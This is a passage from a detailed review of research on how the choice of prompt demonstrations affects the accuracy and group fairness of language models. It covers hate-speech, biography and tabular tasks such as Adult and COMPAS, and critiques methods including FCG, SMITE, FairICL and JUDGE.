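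Four models beat chance almost everywhere: davinci-003, GPT-3.5-turbo, Flan-UL2 and the chat version of Llama 2 13B. The one exception is GPT-3.5-turbo on the tweets without demonstrations, at 44.8. Averaging only these four gives a different picture:

| Demonstrations | HateXplain | Biographies | Tweets | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4 / 83.7 | 79.8 / 89.5 | 59.4 / 96.7 | 67.2 / 90.0 |
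| Random | 66.9 / 77.4 | 83.4 / 86.1 | 63.6 / 97.4 | 71.3 / 86.9 |
| Similar | 66.9 / 75.7 | 85.2 / 88.4 | 66.4 / 98.6 | 72.8 / 87.6 |
| Diverse | 65.4 / 70.8 | 81.8 / 86.3 | 64.7 / 95.5 | 70.6 / 84.2 |
| Same group | 65.2 / 85.1 | 83.4 / 88.4 | 64.1 / 97.4 | 70.9 / 90.3 |
| Representative | 66.9 / 80.6 | 83.4 / 87.4 | 64.0 / 96.9 | 71.4 / 88.3 |

Random demonstrations still make these four models more accurate and less fair on average, but by smaller amounts. Averaged over the three datasets, F1 rises by 4 points instead of 11, and fairness falls by 3 points instead of 4.6. The effect on fairness varies among the four. On HateXplain, random demonstrations raised Flan-UL2's fairness from 71.0 to 83.8 but lowered the Llama 2 model's from 93.5 to 71.1.

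### Whether similarity is the best choice

The 2023 version concludes that "on average, similarity is the better option". The published conclusion omits this sentence, but the body of the paper still describes similarity as the best trade-off between performance and fairness.

Similar demonstrations give the highest average F1, whether the average covers all 12 models or only four. Representative demonstrations are slightly fairer on average, scoring 89.5 to 88.7 with all 12 models and 88.3 to 87.6 with four. These differences of less than a point are too small to show that either method is fairer, especially since the representative prompts use only one set of ten examples per dataset. The results also vary by dataset. Similar demonstrations are the fairest setting on the tweets but one of the least fair on HateXplain.

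Whether similarity offers the best trade-off therefore depends on how much fairness one would give up for a point of F1. Selecting examples by similarity also takes more work, because it needs a large labelled pool and a new prompt for every case, while a representative prompt needs only ten labelled examples whose groups are known.

### Demonstrations from the same group

Averaged across all 12 models, diverse demonstrations score lower than same-group demonstrations on both performance and fairness. Across the four working models, same-group demonstrations are the fairest setting on average, at 90.3, just ahead of no demonstrations. Aguirre and colleagues expected same-group demonstrations to make predictions fairer and were surprised to find them the least successful setting on both measures, but these averages contradict that finding.

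The lowest same-group scores come from models that performed below chance. LLaMA 13B had a fairness score of 48.7 on HateXplain with an F1 of 36.0, and Llama 2 13B had a fairness score of 87.2 on the tweets with an F1 of 21.8.

The case for same-group demonstrations isn't strong either. Much of their lead comes from the Llama 2 chat model, which scored 93.3 on HateXplain with them and 71.1 with random demonstrations. Without that model, they are still the fairest setting on HateXplain, but only by about 2 points. On the biographies, they tie with similar demonstrations. They might plausibly help because a prompt containing only women can't show women and men in different occupations. But women and men then get different prompts, and an accidental difference between the prompts could create a gap. None of the six settings draws all its demonstrations from the minority group regardless of the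 test case, an approach that did well in Hu and colleagues' experiments on tabular data.

The researchers also combined methods, using six of the open models. About 80% of the similar demonstrations already came from the test case's own group, so requiring all ten to come from that group would replace only about two. Yet Flan-UL2's F1 on the biographies fell from 85.3 to 31.9, and LLaMA 13B's from 78.7 to 11.3. Such large drops after so small a change may reflect a fault in how the prompts were built.

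On the biographies, choosing diverse examples within the same group instead of random ones raised LLaMA 65B's F1 from 73.2 to 79.9 and its fairness from 85.2 to 96.6. The researchers therefore suggest, as a rule of thumb, choosing either diverse examples within a group or similar examples from all groups. The first option did worse on the tweets, where the same change lowered the model's fairness from 92.5 to 73.0.

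### Stating the group in the prompt

In another test on those six models, the researchers stated each person's demographic group in both the demonstrations and the test case. They took the idea from earlier work in which such information had improved classifiers' performance.

Adding demonstrations often improved performance, sometimes by getting a model to answer at all. With diverse demonstrations, Alpaca 13B's F1 on the biographies rose from 1.7 to 80.0. Its fairness score fell from 100 to 81.0, but the perfect score was meaningless at an F1 of 1.7.

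Other losses of fairness are harder to dismiss. On HateXplain, again with diverse demonstrations, stating the group lowered LLaMA 65B's fairness from 60.7 to 34.4 while raising its F1 from 49.6 to 63.7, both above chance. Alpaca 7B changed in much the same way.

Flan-UL2 was the only one of the six models that worked well throughout. On HateXplain, its fairness rose by 3 to 11 points in all six settings, but its F1 fell in all of them. On the tweets, its fairness fell slightly in every setting, and on the biographies it rose in three settings and fell in three. Stating the group affects predictions, but the direction of the effect depends on the model and the task.

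### Comparison with fine-tuned classifiers

Aguirre and colleagues also fine-tuned small language models on the full training sets. They used BERTweet, which had learned from tweets, for HateXplain and the tweets, and RoBERTa for the biographies. They trained each one in the usual way and then again with a fairness loss, an extra penalty for unequal recall. The second version minimises

average prediction loss + λ · max(0, ε − ε_t)

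where ε measures how far apart the groups' recalls are, ε_t is the tolerated amount (here 0), and λ sets the weight of the penalty. ε is the logarithm of the largest ratio between two groups' recalls, so recalls of 0.90 and 0.70 give ln(0.90/0.70) ≈ 0.25, and equal recalls give 0.

| F1 / fairness | HateXplain | Biographies | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 72.7 / 40.0 | 79.6 / 91.2 | 76.6 / 83.9 |
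| Fine-tuned with fairness loss | 73.2 / 86.9 | 77.5 / 92.0 | 76.5 / 88.7 |
| Prompted model with the highest F1 | 70.0 / 74.0 | 86.9 / 88.2 | 71.1 / 99.5 |

On HateXplain, the fairness loss raised BERTweet's fairness from 40.0 to 86.9 without lowering its F1. No choice of demonstrations had such a large effect in a model that was already working. The researchers conclude that prompted models tend to be fairer than fine-tuned ones but perform much worse. They cite the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, which scored 99.1 for fairness on HateXplain with no demonstrations, but whose F1 of 48.5 was barely above chance and about 25 points below that of BERTweet with the fairness loss.

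The biographies are an exception. Flan-UL2 with no demonstrations scored 86.7 for F1 and 92.8 for fairness, and GPT-3.5-turbo with similar demonstrations scored 86.7 and 92.4. Both models scored higher than either version of RoBERTa on F1 and fairness, though they led the version with the fairness loss by less than a point in fairness.

Conventional classifiers are still fairer than newer language models on tabular data. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, GPT-5 with no demonstrations was 83.3% accurate on Adult, and its recall differed by 0.32 between the sexes. Conventional classifiers with no fairness correction were slightly more accurate and had a gap of only 0.10. Across six tasks, classifiers with a fairness correction had recall gaps about 60% smaller than those of GPT-4o-mini with various fairness-oriented prompts. Fine-tuning a language model on the full training set improved on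 prompting but did not make the model significantly fairer than the conventional methods.

### Tests on newer models

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model from 2025, on online comments that mention a race, gender or religion. Adding examples to the prompt raised the model's accuracy by 0.6 to 2 points, but it also widened the accuracy gaps between groups for all three attributes, by 2 points or less. This resembles the earlier pattern on HateXplain, though the changes are small and other measures moved in both directions. For religion, for example, the gap in false positive rates narrowed.

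*Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared random, similar and diverse demonstrations on eye images, using Qwen2.5-VL, which takes both images and text. Here demonstrations made the model fairer on average. The accuracy gap, averaged over gender, race and ethnicity, fell from 9.9 points with no demonstrations to between 6.1 and 7.5 with eight. Similar demonstrations gave the highest accuracy of the three, 65.3%, but also the widest gap between ethnic groups, 15 points. These figures may be unreliable, because another table in the paper attributes the random method's results to the similar one.

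Li and colleagues attribute the gap to imbalance among the chosen demonstrations, and report a correlation of 0.67 between that imbalance and the size of the gap. But the correlation combines different attributes. Ethnicity had the most imbalanced demonstrations and the widest gaps, and a small number of patients in some ethnic groups could cause both.

Newer models also show gaps when the prompt contains no demonstrations. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports that a Llama 3.1 model was 76.4% accurate on women's biographies and 69.2% on men's in a reduced version of Bias in Bios. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) finds that six open models with 14 to 70 billion weights are more likely to continue a text in Standard American English even when it begins in African-American English. Continuing a text is a different task from judging a tweet's mood, so high fairness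 scores on the tweets don't rule out other kinds of dialect bias.

Hate-speech detection has improved greatly since 2023, though the tests differ. In September 2026, Wang and Song (2026, *Same Sentence, Different Construct*) ran four models on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences. All four scored above 95% in balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences. Wang and Song then compared sentences that differed only in the group named. Tencent's Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap.

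## Filling the prompt with examples from the minority group

Aguirre and colleagues' same-group prompts used examples from the same group as each test case, such as male examples for men's biographies, but this helped little. Hu and colleagues used the same prompt for men and women and filled it with examples of women. They concluded in a November 2024 conference paper that deliberately including minority examples makes predictions considerably fairer without making them less accurate. This approach would need only a handful of labelled examples and no access to the model's weights.

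### Two datasets and three mixes

Hu and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, on Adult and on a dataset called Credit. Credit covers 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan in 2005, and the task is to predict whether a customer will miss the next month's payment.

The researchers treat women as the minority in both datasets. In Adult, women are the smaller group and include fewer high earners. But *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) counts 18,112 women and 11,888 men in Credit, so women make up 60.4% of the customers. The rule is therefore about a group that researchers expect to be at a disadvantage, whatever its size.

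Two proportions define the mixes: the share of demonstrations from the minority, and the share with a given label.

| Mix | Share from the minority | Share with one label | Example with 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 women and 4 men with high incomes, 4 women and 4 men with low incomes |
| Minority, even labels | 1 | 0.5 | 8 women with high incomes, 8 with low |
| Minority, one label | 1 | 1 | 16 women, all with the same income label |

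A prompt can be half female and half high earners and still be unbalanced. Eight high-earning men and eight low-earning women fit both proportions, but they make up the fully skewed prompt that widened the gaps in *DecodingTrust*. The example in the table assumes equal numbers of each combination of sex and income.

The ambiguity in the third mix is worse, because Hu and colleagues describe it as all low incomes in one part of the paper and all high incomes in an appendix. Examples of sixteen high-earning women could easily push a model in the opposite direction from examples of sixteen low-earning women.

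### GPT-3.5 on Adult

These are the results for GPT-3.5-turbo, averaged over five random draws of demonstrations:

| Demonstrations | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.223 | 0.320 |
| Balanced | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| All women | 0.158 | 0.186 |

Both gaps are smallest when all the demonstrations are of women, as the rule predicts. But most of the improvement comes from having demonstrations at all. Going from no demonstrations to a balanced set accounts for 0.054 of the 0.065 fall in the demographic parity difference, and for 0.132 of the 0.134 fall in the equalized odds difference. Replacing the men in the prompt with women accounts for the rest.

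That last step involves very few people. The test set has 128 people in each combination of sex and income, so the true and false positive rates in single runs are multiples of 1/128. A change of 0.011 in the demographic parity difference corresponds to a changed answer for about three of the 256 women in each run. A change of 0.002 in the equalized odds difference corresponds to about one person across all five runs combined.

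The printed standard errors make such differences look more reliable than they are. Hu and colleagues seem to have divided the standard deviation of the five runs by 5 instead of the square root of 5, so the correct standard errors are about 2.2 times as large.

Nor did demonstrations help every model. Claude 3 Sonnet had its smallest gap with no demonstrations.

### The rule on later models

In April 2026, *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* tested the same three mixes with 16 demonstrations. In the third mix, every demonstration had the favourable label, which in Adult is a high income. In one experiment, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini on 512 balanced cases from Adult, as Hu and colleagues had done, and averaged three runs.

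| Demonstrations | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 0.143 |
| Random | 74.5% | 0.081 |
| Balanced | 75.7% | 0.035 |
| Women, even labels | 74.6% | 0.068 |
| Women, all high earners | 74.4% | 0.043 |

Again, any demonstrations were better than none, but this time the balanced prompt had the smallest gap. Its gap was smaller than that of the all-female prompt with even labels by the equivalent of about eight women in 256. That difference is too small to show that the minority-first rule does harm, but these results give no evidence that it helps.

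The researchers also ran GPT-4o-mini on test sets with the data's natural mix of groups and labels. Besides Adult and Credit, they used COMPAS, where the task is to predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The table gives the equal opportunity gap, with the favourable label as the positive one. That label is "no default" in Credit and "no reoffending" in COMPAS.

| Task | None | Random | Balanced | Disadvantaged group, even labels | Disadvantaged group, all favourable |
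|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.179 | 0.079 | 0.096 | 0.076 | 0.057 |
| Adult, race | 0.161 | 0.076 | 0.091 | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.149 | 0.196 | 0.026 | 0.055 | 0.158 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.778 | 0.524 | 0.675 | 0.631 | 0.684 |
| Credit, sex | 0.194 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.096 |
| Credit, age | 0.023 | 0.087 | 0.070 | 0.076 | 0.091 |

When the prompt had equal numbers of each label, filling it with examples from the disadvantaged group produced a smaller gap than the balanced prompt on three tasks, a larger gap on two and the same gap on one. The tie was on Credit with sex as the attribute, where accuracy was 62.8% with the disadvantaged group's examples and 71.1% with the balanced prompt.

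The all-favourable mix did best on both Adult tasks but worse than the even-label mix on the other four. One possible reason is that high incomes are rare in Adult, while "no default" and "no reoffending" are the more common labels in their datasets. A prompt full of high-earning women would therefore show a model an outcome it might otherwise underestimate, which a prompt full of customers who paid their bills would not do.

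The label appears to matter even more in newer models. On Adult, GPT-5's average odds difference between the sexes (the mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates) was 0.227 with no examples in the prompt and 0.151 with balanced ones. It was 0.243 when the examples were women with evenly split labels, which is no better than using no examples, and 0.081 when they were high-earning women.

For race, the researchers tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-v3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Compared with the balanced prompt, the prompt filled with examples from the disadvantaged group, with even labels, narrowed the equal opportunity gap for GPT-5 and DeepSeek and widened it slightly for the other two. The all-favourable prompt narrowed the gap for all four models, to between 0.028 and 0.075, but made each of them 1 to 9 percentage points less accurate than random demonstrations did.

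The researchers argue that balanced test sets have made methods of this kind look fairer than they are. Averaged over nine ways of prompting GPT-4o-mini, including zero-shot, the demographic parity difference between the sexes on Adult was 0.074 on balanced cases and 0.162 on randomly drawn ones. Much of that increase may not reflect unfair treatment, since even a perfect classifier would have a gap of about 0.2 on a random sample. The equal opportunity gap, which would be zero for a perfect classifier, hardly changed, at 0.093 on balanced cases and 0.089 on random ones. For race, the equal opportunity gap grew from 0.090 to 0.172, but a random sample of 512 people from Adult contains only about a dozen high earners from racial minorities, and small groups inflate measured gaps.

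### Changing only the stated sex

All-female and all-male prompts differ in more than sex, because the women in the Adult dataset have different jobs, working hours and marital statuses from the men. Any of these differences could alter the predictions, so Hu and colleagues ran a perturbation test, which changes only one feature of the demonstrations.

Researchers took a prompt with female demonstrations and recorded the demographic parity ratio, where 1 is fairest. Then they relabelled the women as men, leaving their other attributes and their incomes unchanged, and ran the model again. They also did the reverse, relabelling men as women. If the sex of the people in the demonstrations had no influence on the model's predictions, neither change should have affected the ratio.

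| People in the demonstrations | Prompt calls them women | Prompt calls them men |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.713 | 0.592 |
| Men | 0.591 | 0.509 |

The ratio fell from 0.713 to 0.592 when the women in the prompts were relabeled as men, and rose from 0.509 to 0.591 when the men were relabeled as women. Because the rest of each prompt stayed the same, the stated sex must have caused the changes, apart from any randomness in the model's output. This is better evidence for the minority-first rule than the comparison of averages, where different people appeared in each prompt.

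Reading down the table shows how the ratio varies with the people's actual sex when the label stays the same. When prompts described everyone as a woman, the ratio was 0.713 if the people really were women and 0.591 if they were men. When prompts described everyone as a man, the ratios were 0.592 and 0.509. The other attributes therefore seem to matter about as much as the word "female". Relabelling the men as women closes only about 40% of the gap between 0.509 and 0.713. This comparison is less secure than the one across the table, since the two sets of people could differ in other ways by chance.

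An all-female prompt may make a model more likely to predict a high income for a woman, because half the women in a prompt with even labels are high earners, compared with only about one in nine in the Adult dataset. The results for GPT-5 only partly fit this explanation. The gap was much smaller when every woman in the prompt was a high earner, but women with even labels didn't help at all. The mechanism can't be the one in the skewed prompts of *DecodingTrust*, where the demonstrations showed men earning more than women, because an all-female prompt contains no men and its base rate parity is therefore undefined.

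*Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025) studies three models that predict the label of a new table row from labelled rows given as context. It compares balancing the groups among those labelled rows with favouring rows whose sensitive attribute is hard to guess from the other columns. The second method consistently narrowed the gaps between groups with little loss of accuracy. Rows chosen this way give a model less chance to associate, say, a typically female occupation with a low income.

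### Flipping the income labels

The perturbation can instead keep each person's sex and change the answer. For example, the prompt can label a low-earning woman as a high earner while leaving her age, job and education the same. This is meant to weaken the link between sex and income, but it also puts false statements in the prompt. Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, summarise earlier experiments in which flipping labels greatly reduced bias but made classification much less accurate. They also cite a study in which balancing the demonstrations by group and label failed to reduce bias, contrary to the GPT-3.5 results above.

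On the balanced test set, flipping lowered GPT-4o-mini's demographic parity difference between the sexes to 0.009, from 0.081 with random demonstrations, and reduced accuracy by only 1.8 points. On test data with the natural mix, flipping lowered the difference from 0.152 to 0.102 in one experiment but raised it from 0.145 to 0.210 in the other, where accuracy also fell from 77.5% to 70.3%.

The larger models lost more. These are the results for race on Adult, with random demonstrations first and flipped labels second:

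| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.7% → 53.6% | 0.141 → 0.167 | 0.189 → 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 81.3% → 56.9% | 0.122 → 0.128 | 0.096 → 0.040 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 81.9% → 70.7% | 0.130 → 0.207 | 0.139 → 0.142 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.2% → 79.0% | 0.125 → 0.167 | 0.117 → 0.100 |

Classifying everyone in Adult as a low earner would be correct about three-quarters of the time. With flipped labels, GPT-5 and DeepSeek did far worse than this baseline. They had evidently learned the false pattern in the demonstrations and applied it to new cases. The demographic parity difference grew for all four models. The equal opportunity gap shrank for three, but a smaller gap means little when a model is wrong almost half the time.

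The models respond to the pairing of a description with an answer, so the sex of the people in a prompt does not alone explain these results. Changing the answers can have a much larger effect than changing who is described.

### Searching within the minority

Even when every demonstration is about a woman, some sets of demonstrations work better than others. Hu and colleagues propose an algorithm, Fairness via Clustering-Genetic (FCG), to find good sets.

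FCG first narrows the pool of candidate examples, because Adult has tens of thousands of rows and there are too many possible sets of eight to try them all. It sorts the training data into clusters of similar people and keeps representative members of each, which leaves a much smaller pool that still covers different kinds of people.

The second stage is a genetic search, which imitates natural selection by scoring candidate sets of demonstrations and favouring the more successful ones in later rounds. FCG's score combines how well the model predicts with how fair its predictions are. Both parts are necessary because a search for fairness alone could select demonstrations that make the model give everyone the same answer. The user then takes demonstrations from the improved pool in the desired mix, such as all women.

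With eight female demonstrations, FCG reduced the demographic parity difference on Adult to 0.066, less than half the 0.158 for all-female prompts without the search. The change is equivalent to more than 20 women out of 256, so it is much harder to dismiss than the earlier change from balanced to all-female prompts. However, the search needs many calls to the model, as well as labels and sensitive attributes for the people it scores. Hu and colleagues' experiments also cover only yes-or-no predictions with sex as the sensitive attribute.

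The way to tell what the search contributes is to compare it with random draws in the same mix. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* allows this for GPT-4o-mini on the balanced test set:

| Mix | Random draw: accuracy, parity difference | FCG: accuracy, parity difference |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75.7%, 0.035 | 67.3%, 0.042 |
| Women, even labels | 74.6%, 0.068 | 74.1%, 0.159 |
| Women, all high earners | 74.4%, 0.043 | 70.7%, 0.083 |

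FCG had the lower accuracy and the larger gap in every mix. On randomly drawn test cases, however, it was more accurate in every mix. With balanced demonstrations, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.9%.

The two results are consistent if FCG made the model predict high incomes less often. The published accuracy and precision for the balanced mix imply that the model found only about 37% of the high earners on the balanced test set, compared with about 76% without the search. Such a model does well when high earners are scarce but badly when they are half the cases. The search could have caused this by scoring candidates on data with the natural mix, where a model that predicts fewer high incomes gets more answers right. In lending, such a model would reject more qualified applicants of both sexes.

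GPT-5 had better results. When FCG chose the demonstrations from high-earning women, GPT-5's equal opportunity gap on Adult was 0.074, down from 0.316 with no demonstrations, and accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, to 82.7%. Most of that improvement probably came from using high-earning women as examples rather than from FCG's search among them, since randomly drawn high-earning women had already lowered GPT-5's average odds difference from 0.227 to 0.081, and FCG lowered it only to 0.066.

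## Searching for the demonstrations that score best on fairness

FCG is one of several methods that search for demonstrations that make a model's predictions both fair and accurate. None can try every possibility, since there are about 990 trillion ordered ways to choose five demonstrations from a pool of 1,000. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026) points out that testing each one means running the model. The methods differ in which candidates they try and which cases they use to score them.

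### Four ways to adjust a prompt

Cherepanova and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, compared example selection with three alternatives. They presented an early version at a 2024 workshop and the full study at the 2025 AIES conference. They tested Llama 3, Mistral, Mixtral and Claude Sonnet models from 2023 and 2024. Besides Adult, they used German Credit, where the task is to judge a bank customer's credit risk, and two sets of 2018 census data from New York, one on income and one on public health insurance. They measured fairness between women and men, and assumed the user has only 50 labelled cases.

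In *fair prompt optimization*, a language model writes a one-sentence instruction, such as a request to give women and men the positive label equally often. The researchers add this instruction to the prompt and measure the selection rates. They show the model the results for the fairest instruction so far and two others, and ask it to write another. They repeat this 100 times.

A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it. *Soft prompt tuning* trains 50 such lists to use in place of written instructions, while the model's weights stay fixed. The training penalises any difference between the sexes in the probability of a positive answer. The method requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

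*Few-shot example selection* gives each test case the most similar people of the same sex as demonstrations, and controls how many of them have the positive label. It tries six shares, from 10% to 100%, separately for women and men, which makes 36 combinations. For example, a woman's prompt might contain 90% high earners and a man's only 30%. The labels are the model's own zero-shot predictions, so the pool of examples needs no true labels.

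In *self-refinement*, the model classifies 40 people at once, then compares the selection rates for women and men and changes some borderline answers if the rates differ by more than 15 percentage points.

The table averages the published results over the four datasets, before and after each method. Both fairness measures are ratios, so 1 is best.

| Method | Models | Accuracy | Demographic parity ratio | Equalized odds ratio |
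|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimization | 3 smaller | 68.0% → 69.6% | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.70 → 0.82 |
| Example selection | 3 smaller | 68.0% → 67.6% | 0.72 → 0.94 | 0.70 → 0.80 |
| Soft prompt tuning | 2 smaller | 69.3% → 67.3% | 0.72 → 0.93 | 0.68 → 0.86 |
| Self-refinement | 2 larger | 69.5% → 67.0% | 0.76 → 0.88 | 0.74 → 0.77 |

Example selection brought selection rates closest together and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. Its lead over prompt optimization comes from a single case, Mistral 7B on Adult. There, the best instruction raised the parity ratio only from 0.36 to 0.55, while selected examples raised it to 0.93 and lowered accuracy from 83% to 80%. Without that case, the two methods tie at 0.94. Cherepanova and colleagues recommend both.

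The high parity ratios partly reflect how the researchers chose which results to report. For these two methods and soft prompts, they looked for settings with a ratio of at least 0.9 and reported the one with the best accuracy on the 50 labelled cases. Some of the models were also poor classifiers. Mixtral's parity ratio of 0.97 on German Credit with selected examples means little, because it classified only 46% of the customers correctly, which is worse than random guessing.

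Similarity was essential, since raising the share of positive labels had no clear effect on selection rates when the researchers used random people instead of similar ones.

The methods require very different numbers of model calls. For 1,000 test cases, example selection takes about 6,000 calls, one per person for each of the six shares, plus a zero-shot prediction for every pool example it labels. Scoring 100 instructions on the same people takes 100,000 calls, though the prompts are shorter and reusing the selected instruction then takes little computation. Self-refinement takes about 50 calls, since each one covers 40 people.

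### A validation set that changes with the test cases

A validation set is a group of labelled cases, separate from the test set, on which researchers compare candidates. It normally stays the same throughout. Chhikara, Ghosh and Chakraborty (2025), in *SMITE*, argue that demonstrations should prove themselves on cases similar to the ones the model is about to classify. They therefore build a new validation set for each batch of test cases:

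1. Take 20 test cases. For each, find the 15 most similar training cases of the same sex.
2. Set aside the closest match as a stand-in for the test case. The 20 stand-ins, whose true labels are available, are the validation set.
3. Start a small set of demonstrations for each test case, containing only its second-closest match.
4. Put each small set in a prompt by itself and measure the model's error on the stand-ins. Then do the same with all the small sets combined.
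5. Add the next-closest match to the small set that had the largest error, and return to step 4.
6. After ten rounds, classify the real test cases with the combined set that had the lowest error.

The error is

E = α · (share of wrong answers) + (1 − α) · (demographic parity difference)

and Chhikara and colleagues set α to 0.5, which weights accuracy and fairness equally.

They tested four models, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o-mini, with sex as the sensitive attribute. These are averages over the four:

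| Demonstrations | Adult: accuracy | Adult: parity difference | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 0.27 | 62.2% | 0.30 |
| Random | 72.5% | 0.24 | 62.9% | 0.22 |
| Closest matches | 74.6% | 0.19 | 64.0% | 0.22 |
| SMITE | 74.6% | 0.16 | 65.1% | 0.19 |

SMITE had a smaller gap than the closest matches for every model on both datasets. But Chhikara and colleagues didn't run the same search with a fixed validation set, so their results can't show whether changing the validation set helps. The improvement could come from the search itself or from using more demonstrations.

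Their most striking figure also appears to be a mistake. They report that Llama's combined error on Adult fell from 0.246 with random examples to 0.148 with SMITE, but their own formula gives 0.195 for SMITE, only slightly better than the 0.205 for the closest matches. Llama's parity ratio on Adult was no better with SMITE than with the closest matches. The parity difference can shrink without the ratio improving if a model predicts fewer high incomes for both sexes.

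The researchers acknowledge that the search is slow. Each round takes 21 model calls, so a batch of 20 people needs 210 calls before the model classifies anyone. Only one small set changes between rounds, so saving the other scores would reduce the total to 39.

### Ranking examples by a learned concept

*Fair In-Context Learning via Latent Concept Variables* (Bhaila, Van and colleagues, 2024) presents FairICL, a method that selects examples without trial runs. It trains a small model to identify useful examples, then passes them to a larger model.

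They begin by generating artificial people whose sex is unrelated to their income. The Adult training data contains 6,363 high-earning men and 1,105 high-earning women, while the artificial data has about 7,500 of each. To create a person, they draw an income level at random, then add attributes one at a time, copying each value from real people who match the choices so far. This preserves useful patterns, such as the link between occupation and income. They draw sex at random, then choose a marital status and family relationship to fit it, because a word like "husband" would reveal a person's sex.

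Next they add ten new tokens to the vocabulary of Llama 2 7B. They train only the numbers that represent these tokens, using records of both real and artificial people, until putting the tokens at the start of a prompt helps the model predict income. The tokens then represent the task, which the researchers call a latent concept. They score every real training example by the probability the model assigns to the ten tokens when they follow that example. They keep the 100 highest-scoring examples and randomly choose four of them for each test case.

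With Llama 2 13B on a balanced test set, random demonstrations gave an equal opportunity gap of 0.11 and a demographic parity difference of 0.14. FairICL reduced these to 0.03 and 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.7%. The improvement seems to come from the artificial people, since the gaps were 0.12 and 0.16 when the researchers trained the tokens without them. Generating these people carefully also matters, as Llama 2 7B was only 58.6% accurate when the researchers drew every attribute independently.

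### Balanced neighbours and a fixed jury

*On Demonstration Selection for Improving Fairness in Language Models*, a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper by Song Wang and colleagues, tries to counter bias in both the data and the model. Its method, FADS, filters the pool of demonstrations for each kind of bias, then gives every test case similar examples that are spread evenly over groups and labels. Li and colleagues describe a version of these steps in a study of medical images that shares authors with the workshop paper. They sort the pool into 64 clusters and keep those in which each combination of group and label makes up about a quarter of the examples. From these clusters they take the two examples of each combination that are closest to the test case, for a total of eight demonstrations.

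The workshop paper reports that FADS outperformed other strategies. *Let The Jury Decide* (Halim, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested FADS again alongside FairICL, FCG and its own method, JUDGE.

JUDGE uses a fixed validation set, the "jury", with equal numbers of each combination of group and label. It tries every candidate as the only demonstration and keeps the one that gives the best mix of accuracy and demographic parity on the jury. It then tries each remaining candidate alongside those already chosen, again keeping the best, until the prompt is full. Every test case gets the same demonstrations.

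These are averages over four models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 32 billion weights, and four datasets, with five demonstrations in each prompt:

| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.5% | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Balanced | 68.1% | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| FADS | 73.0% | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| FairICL | 71.9% | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| FCG | 74.0% | 0.13 | 0.14 |
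| JUDGE | 75.4% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

On average, predictions were slightly fairer with FADS and FairICL than with random examples, but the improvement was much smaller than Bhaila and colleagues had found for FairICL. Three people worked on both FairICL and JUDGE, so the test probably wasn't biased against FairICL. Halim and colleagues suggest that rankings learned from a Llama model may work less well for other models.

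FCG and JUDGE, which test candidate demonstrations on the model that will make the predictions, had by far the smallest gaps. But JUDGE's lead comes from experiments run by its developers, and FCG's small gap conflicts with its results on GPT-4o-mini, where it did worse than randomly chosen demonstrations on balanced test cases.

Halim and colleagues also tried choosing the five demonstrations that scored best individually. On Adult, the resulting predictions were much less fair than JUDGE's, and on COMPAS they were less accurate. An example that works well alone can work badly with others, which is a problem for any method that scores examples one by one.

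With 100 candidates and a jury of 100, choosing five demonstrations takes about 50,000 predictions. The user runs this search once per task, but may have to repeat it for a new model. With random demonstrations on Adult, Gemma 2 had a demographic parity difference of 0.39 and Llama 3 only 0.19, so a set that suits one model may not suit another.

### Overfitting to the validation cases

A search that keeps the best of many noisy scores partly selects for luck. Suppose 36 sets of demonstrations all have a true gap of 0.10, and a researcher measures each on a different sample of 200 men and 200 women. The standard error of each measurement is about 0.05, so the smallest of the 36 measured gaps will usually be close to zero. Using the same people for every set reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

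This problem may affect Cherepanova and colleagues' results, because they chose which settings to report by measuring demographic parity on the test set. They justify this by arguing that demographic parity needs no true labels, so a user can measure it directly on the people to be classified. That works if everyone is known in advance, as when a college considers all its applicants together, but it doesn't show that the chosen settings would be equally fair to people who apply later. Accuracy was the only thing they measured on separate cases. They used 50 of these, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of 11 percentage points either way.

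Chhikara and colleagues measured their final results on real test cases, so they aren't inflated in this way. But each search relied on only 20 stand-ins. If ten are women, one changed answer about a woman moves the women's selection rate by 0.10, so the search may often choose the wrong set of demonstrations.

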